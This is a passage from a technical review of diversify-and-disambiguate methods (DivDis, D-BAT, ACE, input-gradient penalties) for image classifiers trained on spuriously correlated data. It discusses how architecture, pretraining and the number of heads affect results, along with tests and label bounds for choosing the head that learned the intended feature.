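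The second-best network scores 10 to 21 points below the best, depending on the method and dataset. No network is best on both datasets. ImageNet accuracy does not predict which network will be best either, because the MAE transformer has the highest ImageNet accuracy of the group but does not come first anywhere in the table.

The Office-Home columns are weak evidence of which feature a head learns. The supervised transformer leads the MAE transformer by 17.3 points under D-BAT, but it already leads by 14.7 points under ordinary training, so most of the gap reflects a better network.

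Waterbirds-CC is much stronger evidence. The supervised ResNet-50 and the supervised transformer do about equally badly under ordinary training, at 30.1% and 33.1%. Under DivDis, with the same loss and the same U, one reaches 70.5% and the other falls to 22.7%.

Some of these failures may come from the optimizer. Benoit and colleagues tuned the diversity weight for each network but used the same learning rate for all of them on these two datasets. DivDis scored only 10.3% on Office-Home with the DINO transformer, which reached 55.5% under ordinary training. That looks more like failed training than a head that settled on another feature.

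The labels used in pretraining also seem to matter. ImageNet's classes include dozens of bird species, so a supervised network has already learned to tell birds apart on many backgrounds. The three self-supervised ResNet-50s were pretrained on the same images without those labels, and none exceeded 49.4% on Waterbirds-CC. Some of the apparent inductive bias here is probably supervision from another dataset, so accuracy is likely to be lower for concepts that have no counterpart in the pretraining labels.

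Both original papers used supervised ResNets, and the supervised ResNet-50 happens to be the best choice on Waterbirds-CC for both methods. Their published results on birds therefore reflect a favorable choice of architecture and pretraining.

### One dataset, two networks

Benoit and colleagues built data on which D-BAT succeeds with a simple fully connected network (an MLP) and fails with a ResNet18. They showed that changing only the unlabeled data U reverses the result.

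1. They divided CIFAR-10's ten classes into two groups of five and took the groups as the true labels.
2. They chose two other ways of dividing the same images in two. One has a high agreement score for MLPs and the other for ResNet18s, and both score higher than the true labels. Atanov and colleagues had found such labelings earlier by searching for ones that networks learn consistently.
3. As source data, they kept about 12,000 images on which all three labelings agree. An MLP trained on these images tends to learn the MLP labeling, and a ResNet18 tends to learn the ResNet labeling.
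4. To strengthen this tendency, they trained both networks on the source data in the ordinary way and replaced each labeling on the remaining images with the predictions of its own network.
5. From the remaining images, they chose about 24,000 for U, in two versions. In one, the MLP labeling is always wrong and the ResNet labeling is right half the time. In the other, the roles are reversed.

The table gives D-BAT's accuracy in percent on held-out images with the same mixture as U.

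| Unlabeled data | MLP | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| MLP labeling always wrong, ResNet labeling right half the time | 89.2 | 56.7 |
| ResNet labeling always wrong, MLP labeling right half the time | 55.4 | 77.0 |

The mix rate explains the pattern. In the top row, an MLP's first head is wrong on all of U, so a second head that contradicts it everywhere is right on all of U. A ResNet18's first head is right on half of U, so a second head that contradicts it everywhere is also right on half.

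D-BAT's objective does not distinguish these outcomes. The MLP labeling and the true labels both fit the source data and disagree on every picture in the top row's U. The same is true of the ResNet labeling and a head that matches it on the source data but reverses it on U. If the heads predict with full confidence, both pairs have zero source loss and zero agreement loss, but only the first pair includes the true labels. The architecture determines what the first head learns, and therefore which pair D-BAT reaches.

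Once D-BAT has fixed its first head, only one labeling of U minimizes the agreement loss, so the experiment doesn't show how a network chooses among tied labelings for the second head. Benoit and colleagues also designed the data to make the best architecture depend on U, and they compare the construction to an adversarial attack. The experiment therefore proves that this dependence is possible, but not that it is common.

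The effect was weaker when a transformer was paired with a ResNet18. On the U that favored the transformer, the transformer scored 76.4% and the ResNet18 58.1%. On the other U, the transformer scored 68.1% and the ResNet18 79.0%. The construction was not tried with DivDis, whose joint training and mutual information loss make such a test hard to design.

### When more heads help

Benoit and colleagues tested whether a third or later head might learn the right feature when the second learns the wrong one. They used up to five heads with the second-best network for each method and dataset and found no meaningful gain. With D-BAT on Waterbirds-CC, the second model scored 57.1%, and the next three scored between 44.5% and 45.5%. On Office-Home, all of D-BAT's later models scored within about a point of the second. DivDis with five heads did slightly worse than with two on both datasets.

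With only two classes, D-BAT's loss gives a third head little to learn from. If the first two heads contradict each other on a picture, any class the third predicts will match one of theirs. When all three are 90% confident, the third head's two agreement terms add up to 1.91 whichever class it predicts, compared with 1.39 if it stays undecided. Minimizing the loss therefore pushes the third head towards indecision on pictures where the first two disagree, and towards contradicting both on the rest.

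Mutual information doesn't have this limit, because many labelings can be independent of one another. DivDis has a different problem, as its accuracy on Waterbirds-CC fell when the number of heads grew to 64. Benoit and colleagues suspect that averaging over all pairs prevents the loss from being optimized well, and they suggest penalizing the worst pair instead. The published DivDis code supports their explanation. It multiplies each pair's mutual information by 1/K², where K is the number of heads, so two identical, confident heads add 0.17 to the loss when they are the only heads and 0.0002 when they are two of 64.

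Lee and colleagues found that extra heads helped on a task with more than two features. Each input is a collage of four small pictures, showing a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. All four predict the label in the source data, but they vary independently in U. Four test sets measure whether any head has learned each feature. The table gives the best head's accuracy in percent, with 50% equivalent to guessing. The top row shows accuracy after training on collages in which only the tested feature predicts the label.

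| | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best attainable | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |
| DivDis, 2 heads | 98.1 | 66.5 | 62.5 | 51.5 |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4 | 75.1 | 66.1 | 53.4 |

Two heads scored well above chance on three features, so at least one head must have mixed two of them. With four heads, each can learn a different feature. This is consistent with the results of Benoit and colleagues, because Waterbirds-CC has only two known features. Two heads can learn both, which leaves no obvious feature for a third. The collages were built with four features that are independent in U, and the mutual information loss favors heads whose predictions are independent there.

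The collages are also a clear case where inductive bias determines which minimizer training finds. Suppose each picture is coded 0 or 1 according to the label it goes with in the source data. A head that outputs 1 when an odd number of three chosen pictures are coded 1 fits the source data perfectly, because all four codes match there. On U, its output is independent of each picture taken alone. There are four such parity rules and four single-picture rules, and all eight are pairwise independent on U. Any four of them therefore minimize both the source loss and the mutual information, which gives C(8, 4) = 70 solutions, only one of which assigns each head its own picture.

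A parity head would score 50% on all four tests. The heads in the table did much better than that on three features, so training favored the single-picture rules even though the loss didn't, probably because parity is notoriously hard for neural networks to learn.

Lee and colleagues also trained 20 linear heads on their toy problem with points in a plane, and together the heads covered the whole range of straight boundaries that fit the source data. That range is small because the two source quadrants touch at the origin, so every such line passes through that point and only its angle can vary, from 0° to 90°. Ten lines spaced 10° apart would include one that is more than 95% accurate, whichever line in the range is the true boundary.

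Guaranteeing that some head labels at least 90 of 100 pictures correctly, whatever the true labels are, would take at least 6.5 × 10¹⁶ heads, so covering arbitrary labelings is impossible in practice. More heads can help only if the network has already narrowed the possible labelings to a small number.

### Training together or in turn

DivDis heads share a backbone, so each extra head adds few weights, only 34 in the collage network. D-BAT needs another complete network for each extra head, and Benoit and colleagues judged 64 networks too resource-intensive.

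Using separate networks may have made D-BAT less sensitive to the architecture. In the comparison of ten networks, D-BAT beat DivDis on Waterbirds-CC with all four transformers, by up to 36 points, although the even mixture of pictures there should favor DivDis. But the two methods also differ in their loss and order of training, so this comparison doesn't establish which difference is responsible.

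The eight pictures may explain why Pagliardini and colleagues got more complex boundaries, and could lose the simplest solution, when they trained both D-BAT models together. Suppose one head predicts "cow" for any picture with a cow or grass, and the other predicts "cow" only for pictures with a cow on grass. Both fit the source data and disagree on all four exceptions, so their agreement loss equals that of the background and animal heads, but each mixes the two features. D-BAT can't reach this pair if it first trains and freezes a background head.

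DivDis needs that safeguard less because its loss penalizes the mixed pair. When both heads are fully confident, their mutual information is 0.085 instead of zero, and each head also incurs a marginal penalty of 0.13 under an even prior.

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) reached the opposite conclusion about the order of training. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* trains a set of models to respond to different parts of the input. According to the supplement, they began with sequential training and tried a parallel version only as a baseline, but sequential training never matched the parallel version's performance. On the collages, each new model in the sequence used another pixel of the same handwritten digit, and none used a different picture.

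The disagreement probably comes from how each method measures diversity. A model that uses another pixel of the same digit makes almost the same predictions on U as the previous model, so D-BAT's loss would penalize it heavily. Teney and colleagues' penalty doesn't use predictions on U.

### Comparing gradients instead of predictions

That penalty compares input gradients. A model's input gradient lists how much its top score would change if each number in the input changed slightly, so it shows which pixels the model is sensitive to. For two models g₁ and g₂ and an input with features h, the penalty is the dot product

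δ = ∇ₕg₁ · ∇ₕg₂

where each g stands for the top predicted score. It is zero when the gradients are orthogonal, for example when the models are sensitive to different pixels. Training adds up the penalty over all pairs of models on the labeled data. In the collage experiments, h is the pixels themselves. For photographs, it is the output of a pretrained network.

This method does not use U, so training does not reward a model for memorizing unlabeled pictures or recognizing a new camera. It also needs no exceptions in its training data. However, someone must still choose among the models afterward, and Teney and colleagues found no reliable way to set the penalty's weight without labeled data from the new distribution.

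Pagliardini and colleagues object that networks can have orthogonal gradients in many ways and still encode identical information. For example, one head might judge the background by the left half of the picture and another by the right half. Their gradients don't overlap, so the penalty is zero, but both heads classify by background and give the same answers on U. The sequential models that each relied on a different pixel of the same digit had this fault.

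Pagliardini and colleagues also tested the penalty with two heads on pairs of handwritten digits, with a 0 or 1 above a 7 or 9. With some settings the heads lost accuracy on the source data without learning either digit well, and with others they kept their accuracy but barely learned the harder digit. D-BAT learned both digits, but it had unlabeled examples that separated them. They concede that more heads might have helped, since Teney and colleagues use up to 96.

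Teney and colleagues trained 32 models on the collages with the penalty, and the best model for each feature specialized in that feature. The best model on house numbers, for example, scored 79.3% on them and 51.0% to 52.2% on the other three features. The specialization was not perfect, since the best vehicle model also scored 56.1% on clothing.

Lee and colleagues reimplemented the method and compared it with DivDis at two image sizes.

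| Method | Collage size | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty, 16 networks | 16 × 16 | 99.7 | 86.3 | 65.9 | 60.8 |
| Gradient penalty, 16 networks | 32 × 32 | 99.8 | 49.6 | 52.0 | 49.7 |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 16 × 16 | 99.4 | 75.1 | 66.1 | 53.4 |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 32 × 32 | 96.5 | 73.0 | 69.2 | 52.7 |

On the small collages, 16 networks trained with the gradient penalty beat four DivDis heads on house numbers and vehicles, even though only DivDis received unlabeled collages in which the features vary independently. On the larger collages, the gradient method found only the digit. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the number of pixels. A 16 × 16 collage allows 256 mutually orthogonal gradients and a 32 × 32 collage allows 1,024, so networks have many more ways to satisfy the penalty while still relying only on the digit.

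The gradient penalty also failed on the small collages when 16 networks shared a backbone; the networks scored about 50% on everything except the digit. On Waterbirds-CC, two models trained with the penalty reached a worst-group accuracy of 33.4%, no better than the 34.8% reached by two independently trained models.

*Evading the Simplicity Bias* acknowledges that the penalty can't guarantee features that are meaningful to people. Like the losses on U, the penalty allows many solutions, and the network determines which of them training reaches. Lee and colleagues regard the two approaches, which allow different solutions, as complementary.

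### What a bias towards simple functions excludes

The bias that keeps training away from parity rules and arbitrary splits also works against real concepts that are hard to learn. On a scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is the best attainable accuracy, four DivDis heads on the small collages recovered 99% of the digit feature, 63% of the house number, 59% of the clothing and 18% of the vehicle. The vehicle predicts the label as well as the digit does in the source data, but it is harder for that network to recognize.

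The same bias would work against an engineer who wanted one of the parity rules. More pressure to disagree might not help, because it rewards every other labeling with the same loss just as much.

Pagliardini and colleagues accept this limit. They describe D-BAT as a search among the "top-k simplest hypotheses" rather than a way to find complex features for their own sake. That is sensible when the intended concept is the second or third simplest. But simplicity for a network is a poor guide to whether a hypothesis is meaningful to people. Atanov and colleagues found many labelings of ordinary photographs that networks learn consistently and that match no human category, and a second head may learn one of those before it learns the animal.

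Pretraining changes which features are easy for a network to learn. "Waterbird" is much easier to learn for a ResNet-50 that has already learned ImageNet's bird species than for one that starts from random weights, which is probably why pretraining raised accuracy so much while the agreement scores hardly changed. Larger pretraining datasets should make more human concepts easy to learn, but they may also do this for more unintended features.

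Benoit and colleagues suggest giving each head a different architecture or pretraining, so that the result depends less on a single bias. An engineer could instead search for the right network, but if the correlation is complete, the source data can't guide that search, and the engineer would need labels for some of the examples that break the correlation.

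## Tests that separate meaningful from meaningless disagreement

A low diversity loss on U is no evidence that the heads have found a real second feature, because memorized answers, a camera detector and an arbitrary split can all score as well as the animal head or better. To tell these solutions apart, an engineer needs information that the loss did not use, such as fresh pictures or labels.

### Disagreement on fresh pictures

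The easiest test to run needs no labels. The engineer sets aside some unlabeled pictures at random before training, then compares how often the heads disagree on U and on the held-out pictures.

Suppose the heads disagree on 100% of U but on only 5 of 100 fresh pictures. The true rate on fresh pictures is then probably between 2% and 11%, so almost all the disagreement on U comes from memorized answers. If each head gives its answer 90% probability, the agreement loss is 0.20 on U and 1.64 on the fresh pictures, close to the 1.71 it would be if one head copied the other exactly.

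The test can also detect partial memorization. If a copy of the background head has memorized the opposite answer for a tenth of U, the heads disagree on 10% of U but on no fresh pictures. Thirty fresh pictures are enough to detect this, because if the true rate of disagreement on fresh pictures were 10%, there would be only a 4% chance of seeing none in thirty. An engineer who uses the result to choose between training runs needs new pictures for the final check.

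Domain detection passes this test. A head that reverses the background head's answers on grainy pictures disagrees with it on 100% of U and on 100% of fresh pictures from the same camera. The gap between the two rates is zero. It is also zero for the animal head, which disagrees on half of each set if the mixture is even. Collecting more fresh pictures from that camera doesn't change this.

If an engineer suspects that the camera is causing the disagreement, they can add grain to held-out source pictures. A cow on grass is still a cow when the picture is grainy, so a head that changes its prediction is wrong.

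Equal disagreement rates on pictures in U and pictures outside it don't show that a head follows a sensible rule. A head that classifies unfamiliar pictures by whether their pixel values add up to an even number disagrees with the background head on about half of them in both groups.

Țifrea and colleagues made a similar comparison for novelty detection. They argue that a classifier that generalizes well on familiar data has to be smooth, so it should treat fresh novel pictures much like the novel pictures in U. Their ensemble of five did equally well on both sets of novel pictures. The DivDis and D-BAT papers don't report disagreement rates on fresh pictures, but they measured their accuracy gains on Waterbirds with test images outside U, so memorized answers alone could not have produced those gains.

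### Repeating the training

To detect an erratic head, one can check whether other networks learn the same rule from its labels. Atanov, Filatov and colleagues (2022), in *Task Discovery*, studied the agreement score that Benoit and colleagues later used on DivDis and D-BAT. For each labeling of the CIFAR-10 images, they trained a pair of networks on the same 45,000 labeled images and compared the pair's predictions on 5,000 other images. Twenty of the labelings divided the ten classes into two groups of five, and another twenty were random.

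The random labelings scored close to 0.5, the level of chance, and the class-based ones scored clearly higher with all three types of network tested. Any one of three small differences between the two networks in a pair was enough to separate the two kinds of labeling: the starting weights, the order of the data or the small numerical variations of the graphics processor.

Atanov and colleagues found that random labelings scored higher when there were few training images, possibly because training barely changed the networks' weights. When the dataset is small, the engineer should therefore compare the head's score with the score for random labels on the same images.

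A high score is necessary for a useful labeling but not sufficient. One of the high-scoring labelings that Atanov and colleagues found seems to follow the image background. Both the background head and a head that detects the camera would pass this test.

The engineer can also repeat the disagreement training with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a run. If U supports only one real second feature, the second heads from different runs should mostly agree on fresh pictures.

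An experiment by Pagliardini and colleagues suggests that they may not. They trained 20 pairs of models to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, using the other digits as U. They measured each pair's uncertainty on images made by blending a zero with a one or by extrapolating beyond them. Far from the training data, the uncertainty of D-BAT pairs varied considerably between runs. Pagliardini and colleagues explain that models can become diverse in many different configurations, as one would expect if many solutions score about equally well.

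Ordinary pairs hardly varied because both models were confident on those images in every run. Stability does not prove quality, since a network that always learns the background is also perfectly stable.

### Scrambling one feature

A more direct test changes one feature and measures how the head responds. Pagliardini and colleagues call their version randomized accuracy. In their domino images, they keep the lower picture and its label but choose the upper digit at random. Accuracy falls to 50% for a head that relies on the upper digit, while it stays the same for one that relies on the lower picture. On pairs of handwritten digits, D-BAT's first model had high ordinary accuracy but low randomized accuracy, and its second model scored well on both.

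This test can reveal whether a head disagrees only by detecting which domain an input comes from. When Pagliardini and colleagues built U from lower pictures of classes absent from the source and test data, D-BAT still raised randomized accuracy by 28% on the digit pairs and 38% on the dominoes with clothing. A head that only reversed its answer on unfamiliar lower pictures would have gained nothing, because the test data contain no such pictures.

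They also used randomized accuracy to test an earlier method for finding an unbiased subnetwork inside a trained network. On the digit pairs, the subnetworks did no better than chance, apparently because the trained network had learned to ignore the lower digit completely.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) had already used scrambling to show how strongly ordinary training prefers the simplest feature. One experiment used data with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, all predictive. Scrambling all 249 complex features left the AUROC at 1.0, while scrambling the simple one reduced it to 0.5. On domino images that pair a digit with a vehicle, scrambling the vehicles had no effect, although a network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

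Scrambling a feature requires knowing what it is and being able to change it separately from the others. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that there is no general and rigorous definition of a feature, which is why such studies use partly synthetic data. A domino image can be cut in half, but scrambling the background of a cow photograph requires cutting out the cow. An engineer who can do that can also make labeled pictures of cows on sand and train on them. Randomized accuracy is therefore more useful to researchers evaluating a method than to engineers with a new dataset.

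Scrambling also misses behavior that the test pictures don't trigger. Suppose a head classifies clear pictures by the animal but reverses the background head's answers on grainy ones. It passes the test if all the scrambled pictures are clear.

### Looking at what each head uses

Another possible test is to calculate correlations between inputs and predictions, as Lee and colleagues did on their toy problem. This would expose the two greenness heads described earlier. On U, the heads' predictions have correlations of 0.87 and 0.43 with greenness. If animal and background are unrelated there, both heads have zero correlation with the animal. But someone must first measure greenness and record the animal in each picture. Correlation also misses features that matter only in combination, as in the parity rules on the collages.

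For images, Lee and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the regions that raised a class score. On a source domino that both heads classified the same way, one head's map highlighted the digit and the other's highlighted the vehicle. The maps for six more randomly chosen source images were just as informative. Anyone who knows that the vehicle is the intended feature can then choose a head without labeling anything in U. Lee and colleagues suggest using existing outlines of the objects to automate the comparison.

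Heat maps on source pictures can also raise suspicion about a head that memorizes U or detects the camera. If that head otherwise copies the background head, the maps for both heads should highlight the background. Different maps are weaker evidence of meaningful disagreement, because one head could use grass on the left and the other grass on the right. A map of regions also can't separate two features that occupy the same pixels, such as the color and shape of a digit.

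Existing annotations sometimes allow a similar check without altering any images. In the chest X-ray task, Lee and colleagues measured performance separately for patients with and without a drain. Compared with ordinary training, DivDis raised the AUROC from 0.717 to 0.737 for patients without a drain and left it almost unchanged for those with one (0.904 to 0.902). They conclude that the chosen head relies more on the lung. The change is consistent with that conclusion, but the large remaining difference between the two groups suggests that the head may still rely heavily on drains.

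### What a few labels can prove

The label bound of Lee and colleagues, introduced earlier, is

m = 2(ln 2N − ln δ)/Δ²

The bound on m applies to N heads, a success probability of at least 1 − δ and a gap of Δ in error rate between the two best heads. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that one head's measured error is off by more than Δ/2 is at most 2 · exp(−mΔ²/2), so the probability that this happens to at least one of the N heads is at most 2N · exp(−mΔ²/2). If it happens to none of them, the best head has the lowest measured error. Setting 2N · exp(−mΔ²/2) equal to δ and solving for m gives the bound.

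For two heads and 95% confidence, the numerator is 2(ln 4 − ln 0.05) ≈ 8.76, so a gap of 20 percentage points requires about 220 labels and a gap of 50 points requires 36. For a fixed gap, the number of labels grows slowly with the number of heads. With 64 heads, a 50-point gap requires 63 labels, but the gap between the best two heads is likely to be smaller, which would increase the number required.

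The bound is often far too conservative. On an evenly mixed target set, the animal and background heads differ by 50 points in accuracy, and the animal head is right whenever they disagree. Labeling randomly chosen pictures fails to separate the heads only if they agree on every labeled picture, and a coin toss then still picks the right head half the time. Four labels therefore give a 97% chance of picking the right head.

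In experiments, a small number of labels was enough. Lee and colleagues found that labeling 32 randomly chosen images worked well on dominoes with digits and vehicles. On the completely correlated versions of Waterbirds and CelebA, DivDis with 4 labels did better than two other methods with 128. One added the labeled images to ordinary training, and the other used them to retrain a network's last layer.

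But the best head can still be inaccurate. The bound depends only on the accuracy gap between heads, so it gives the same 220 labels for heads with accuracies of 45% and 25% as for heads with 95% and 75%. Lee and colleagues showed the problem on Waterbirds-CC by applying their selection stage to two independently trained networks. Worst-group accuracy was 36.0%, compared with 34.8% for the plain ensemble and 82.4% for DivDis.

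Labeling a random sample also gives a rough measure of quality. With 220 labels, both heads' measured accuracies have a 95% chance of being within 10 points of their true values. However, overall accuracy can hide the failure that matters, because the background head still scores about 95% if only 5% of the target pictures are exceptions.

### Labeling the points of greatest disagreement

By default, DivDis selects the pictures where the heads differ most for labeling, rather than random ones. On the dominoes, one such label was enough to identify the better head.

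Labeling only the most extreme disagreements breaks the bound's assumption of random sampling, and these disagreements may not be typical. Suppose two heads disagree on 200 of 1,000 pictures. Head A is right on the 16 most extreme disagreements, perhaps because they all show the same unusual scene, but head B is right on 150 of the other 184. DivDis chooses A, although B is 10 percentage points more accurate over the whole set.

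The labels also no longer measure how good a head is. In a two-class problem, exactly one head is right on each picture where the two disagree, so their accuracies on the labeled pictures add up to 100%. A head can get all 16 right and still be wrong on many pictures where the two heads agree.

The engineer can compromise by labeling a random sample of the pictures on which the heads disagree. If two heads disagree on 40% of U and differ by 20 points in accuracy overall, they differ by 50 points within that 40%. The bound then falls from 220 labels to 36, and it remains valid. These labels can't show whether the heads are right where they agree, so the engineer also needs to label a random sample of the rest of U.

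### Choosing the settings without target labels

An engineer must also choose the weights in the loss and decide when to stop training. Lee and colleagues claim that labeled source data are enough to tune DivDis, because source accuracy and worst-group accuracy rose and fell together across 16 combinations of the two weights on Waterbirds. Average accuracy on target data followed the same pattern. A grid of weights for CelebA, averaged over three runs, gave similar results.

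The table compares DivDis with three methods that give extra weight to hard training examples. It lists each method's worst-group accuracy, in percent, when its settings were chosen by worst-group accuracy and when they were chosen by average accuracy.

| Dataset and basis for the settings | DivDis | JTT | LfF | CVaR DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | 85.6 | 86.7 | 78.0 | 75.9 |
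| Waterbirds, average accuracy | 81.0 | 62.5 | 44.1 | 62.0 |
| CelebA, worst-group accuracy | 55.0 | 81.1 | 77.2 | 64.4 |
| CelebA, average accuracy | 55.0 | 40.6 | 24.4 | 36.1 |

DivDis lost far less than the other three methods when tuned by average accuracy, but on CelebA it did worse than all of them when they were tuned by worst-group accuracy. For DivDis, the average in this table is accuracy on labeled target data, so only the grids support the claim that source labels are enough.

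Both grids use the original datasets, whose source data contain some exceptions to the correlation. On Waterbirds, a head that uses only the background loses about five points of source accuracy because of those exceptions, but it would lose none if the correlation were complete. Lee and colleagues point out that source predictions can't distinguish between functions that all fit the source distribution. Source accuracy can still show when the disagreement weight is large enough to damage the source predictions.

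Daniels and colleagues make the same objection and say that earlier methods lack a principled way to choose a model. They tune ACE by its total validation loss, the source loss on held-out labeled images plus the disagreement loss on held-out unlabeled ones. During validation, they keep the bound fixed and set the disagreement weight to 1, even when training uses a different weight, such as 8 for Waterbirds-CC with a bound of 10%.

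The experiments tested both criteria on five datasets with a complete correlation, using three runs per configuration. The table shows how closely each validation loss tracked test performance on the two concepts.

| Method | Source loss only | Total validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | wrong direction | almost perfectly |
| DivDis | no clear relation | depends on the mix rate |
| D-BAT | strongly | depends on the mix rate |

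The DivDis row contradicts Lee and colleagues' claim in the setting where an engineer most needs it to hold. D-BAT's result makes sense because too much disagreement damages its answers on source data. For ACE, source loss is probably lowest when both heads use the easiest feature, which would explain the reversed relation.

Daniels and colleagues found that total validation loss selected extremely poor D-BAT models on the original Waterbirds data, probably because D-BAT can "overfit" the disagreement loss. They used source accuracy there instead. A weight of 1 is also unsuitable for D-BAT because, as calculated earlier, it favors a head that is only 67% sure of the usual pairings when U is evenly mixed.

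Validation loss can also guide the choice of ACE's bound. Because the loss is an average over the selected images, it should stay about the same until the bound exceeds the true mix rate. Daniels and colleagues found that this signal was very strong on synthetic images but only moderate on Waterbirds and CelebA.

ACE's criterion uses held-out unlabeled pictures, so it includes a form of the fresh-picture test. Suppose two heads disagree on U only because they memorized answers, and both give the background's label with 99% confidence on fresh pictures. Each selected fresh picture then has a loss of about 4.6, compared with 0.02 for heads that confidently disagree on it. A camera detector also gets 0.02, so the criterion can't reject it. The near-perfect correlation comes from datasets whose source and unlabeled examples have no difference like camera grain between them, so it doesn't test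 for this failure.

### Which test detects which failure

The table assumes an evenly mixed U and uses fresh pictures wherever possible. "E" marks entries supported by an experiment, at least in a similar case, and "R" marks entries supported only by reasoning. Scrambling and random labels detect the most failures because both compare the head with the intended answer, which the engineer has to know or pay for.

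| Failure | Held-out disagreement | Agreement score | Scrambled background | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| memorized arbitrary split of U, background elsewhere | detects (R) | detects (E) | detects (R) | detect (R) |
| erratic answers on everything unlike the source data | misses (R) | detects (R) | detects (R) | detect (R) |
| background answers reversed on grainy pictures | misses (R) | misses (R) | detects (R) | detect (R) |
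| animal on clear pictures, background reversed on a few grainy ones | misses (R) | misses (R) | misses (R) | detect only in large numbers (R) |
| two different rules for the same feature | misses (R) | misses (R) | detects (E) | detect (R) |
| consistent labeling unrelated to the task | misses (R) | misses (E) | detects (R) | detect (E) |
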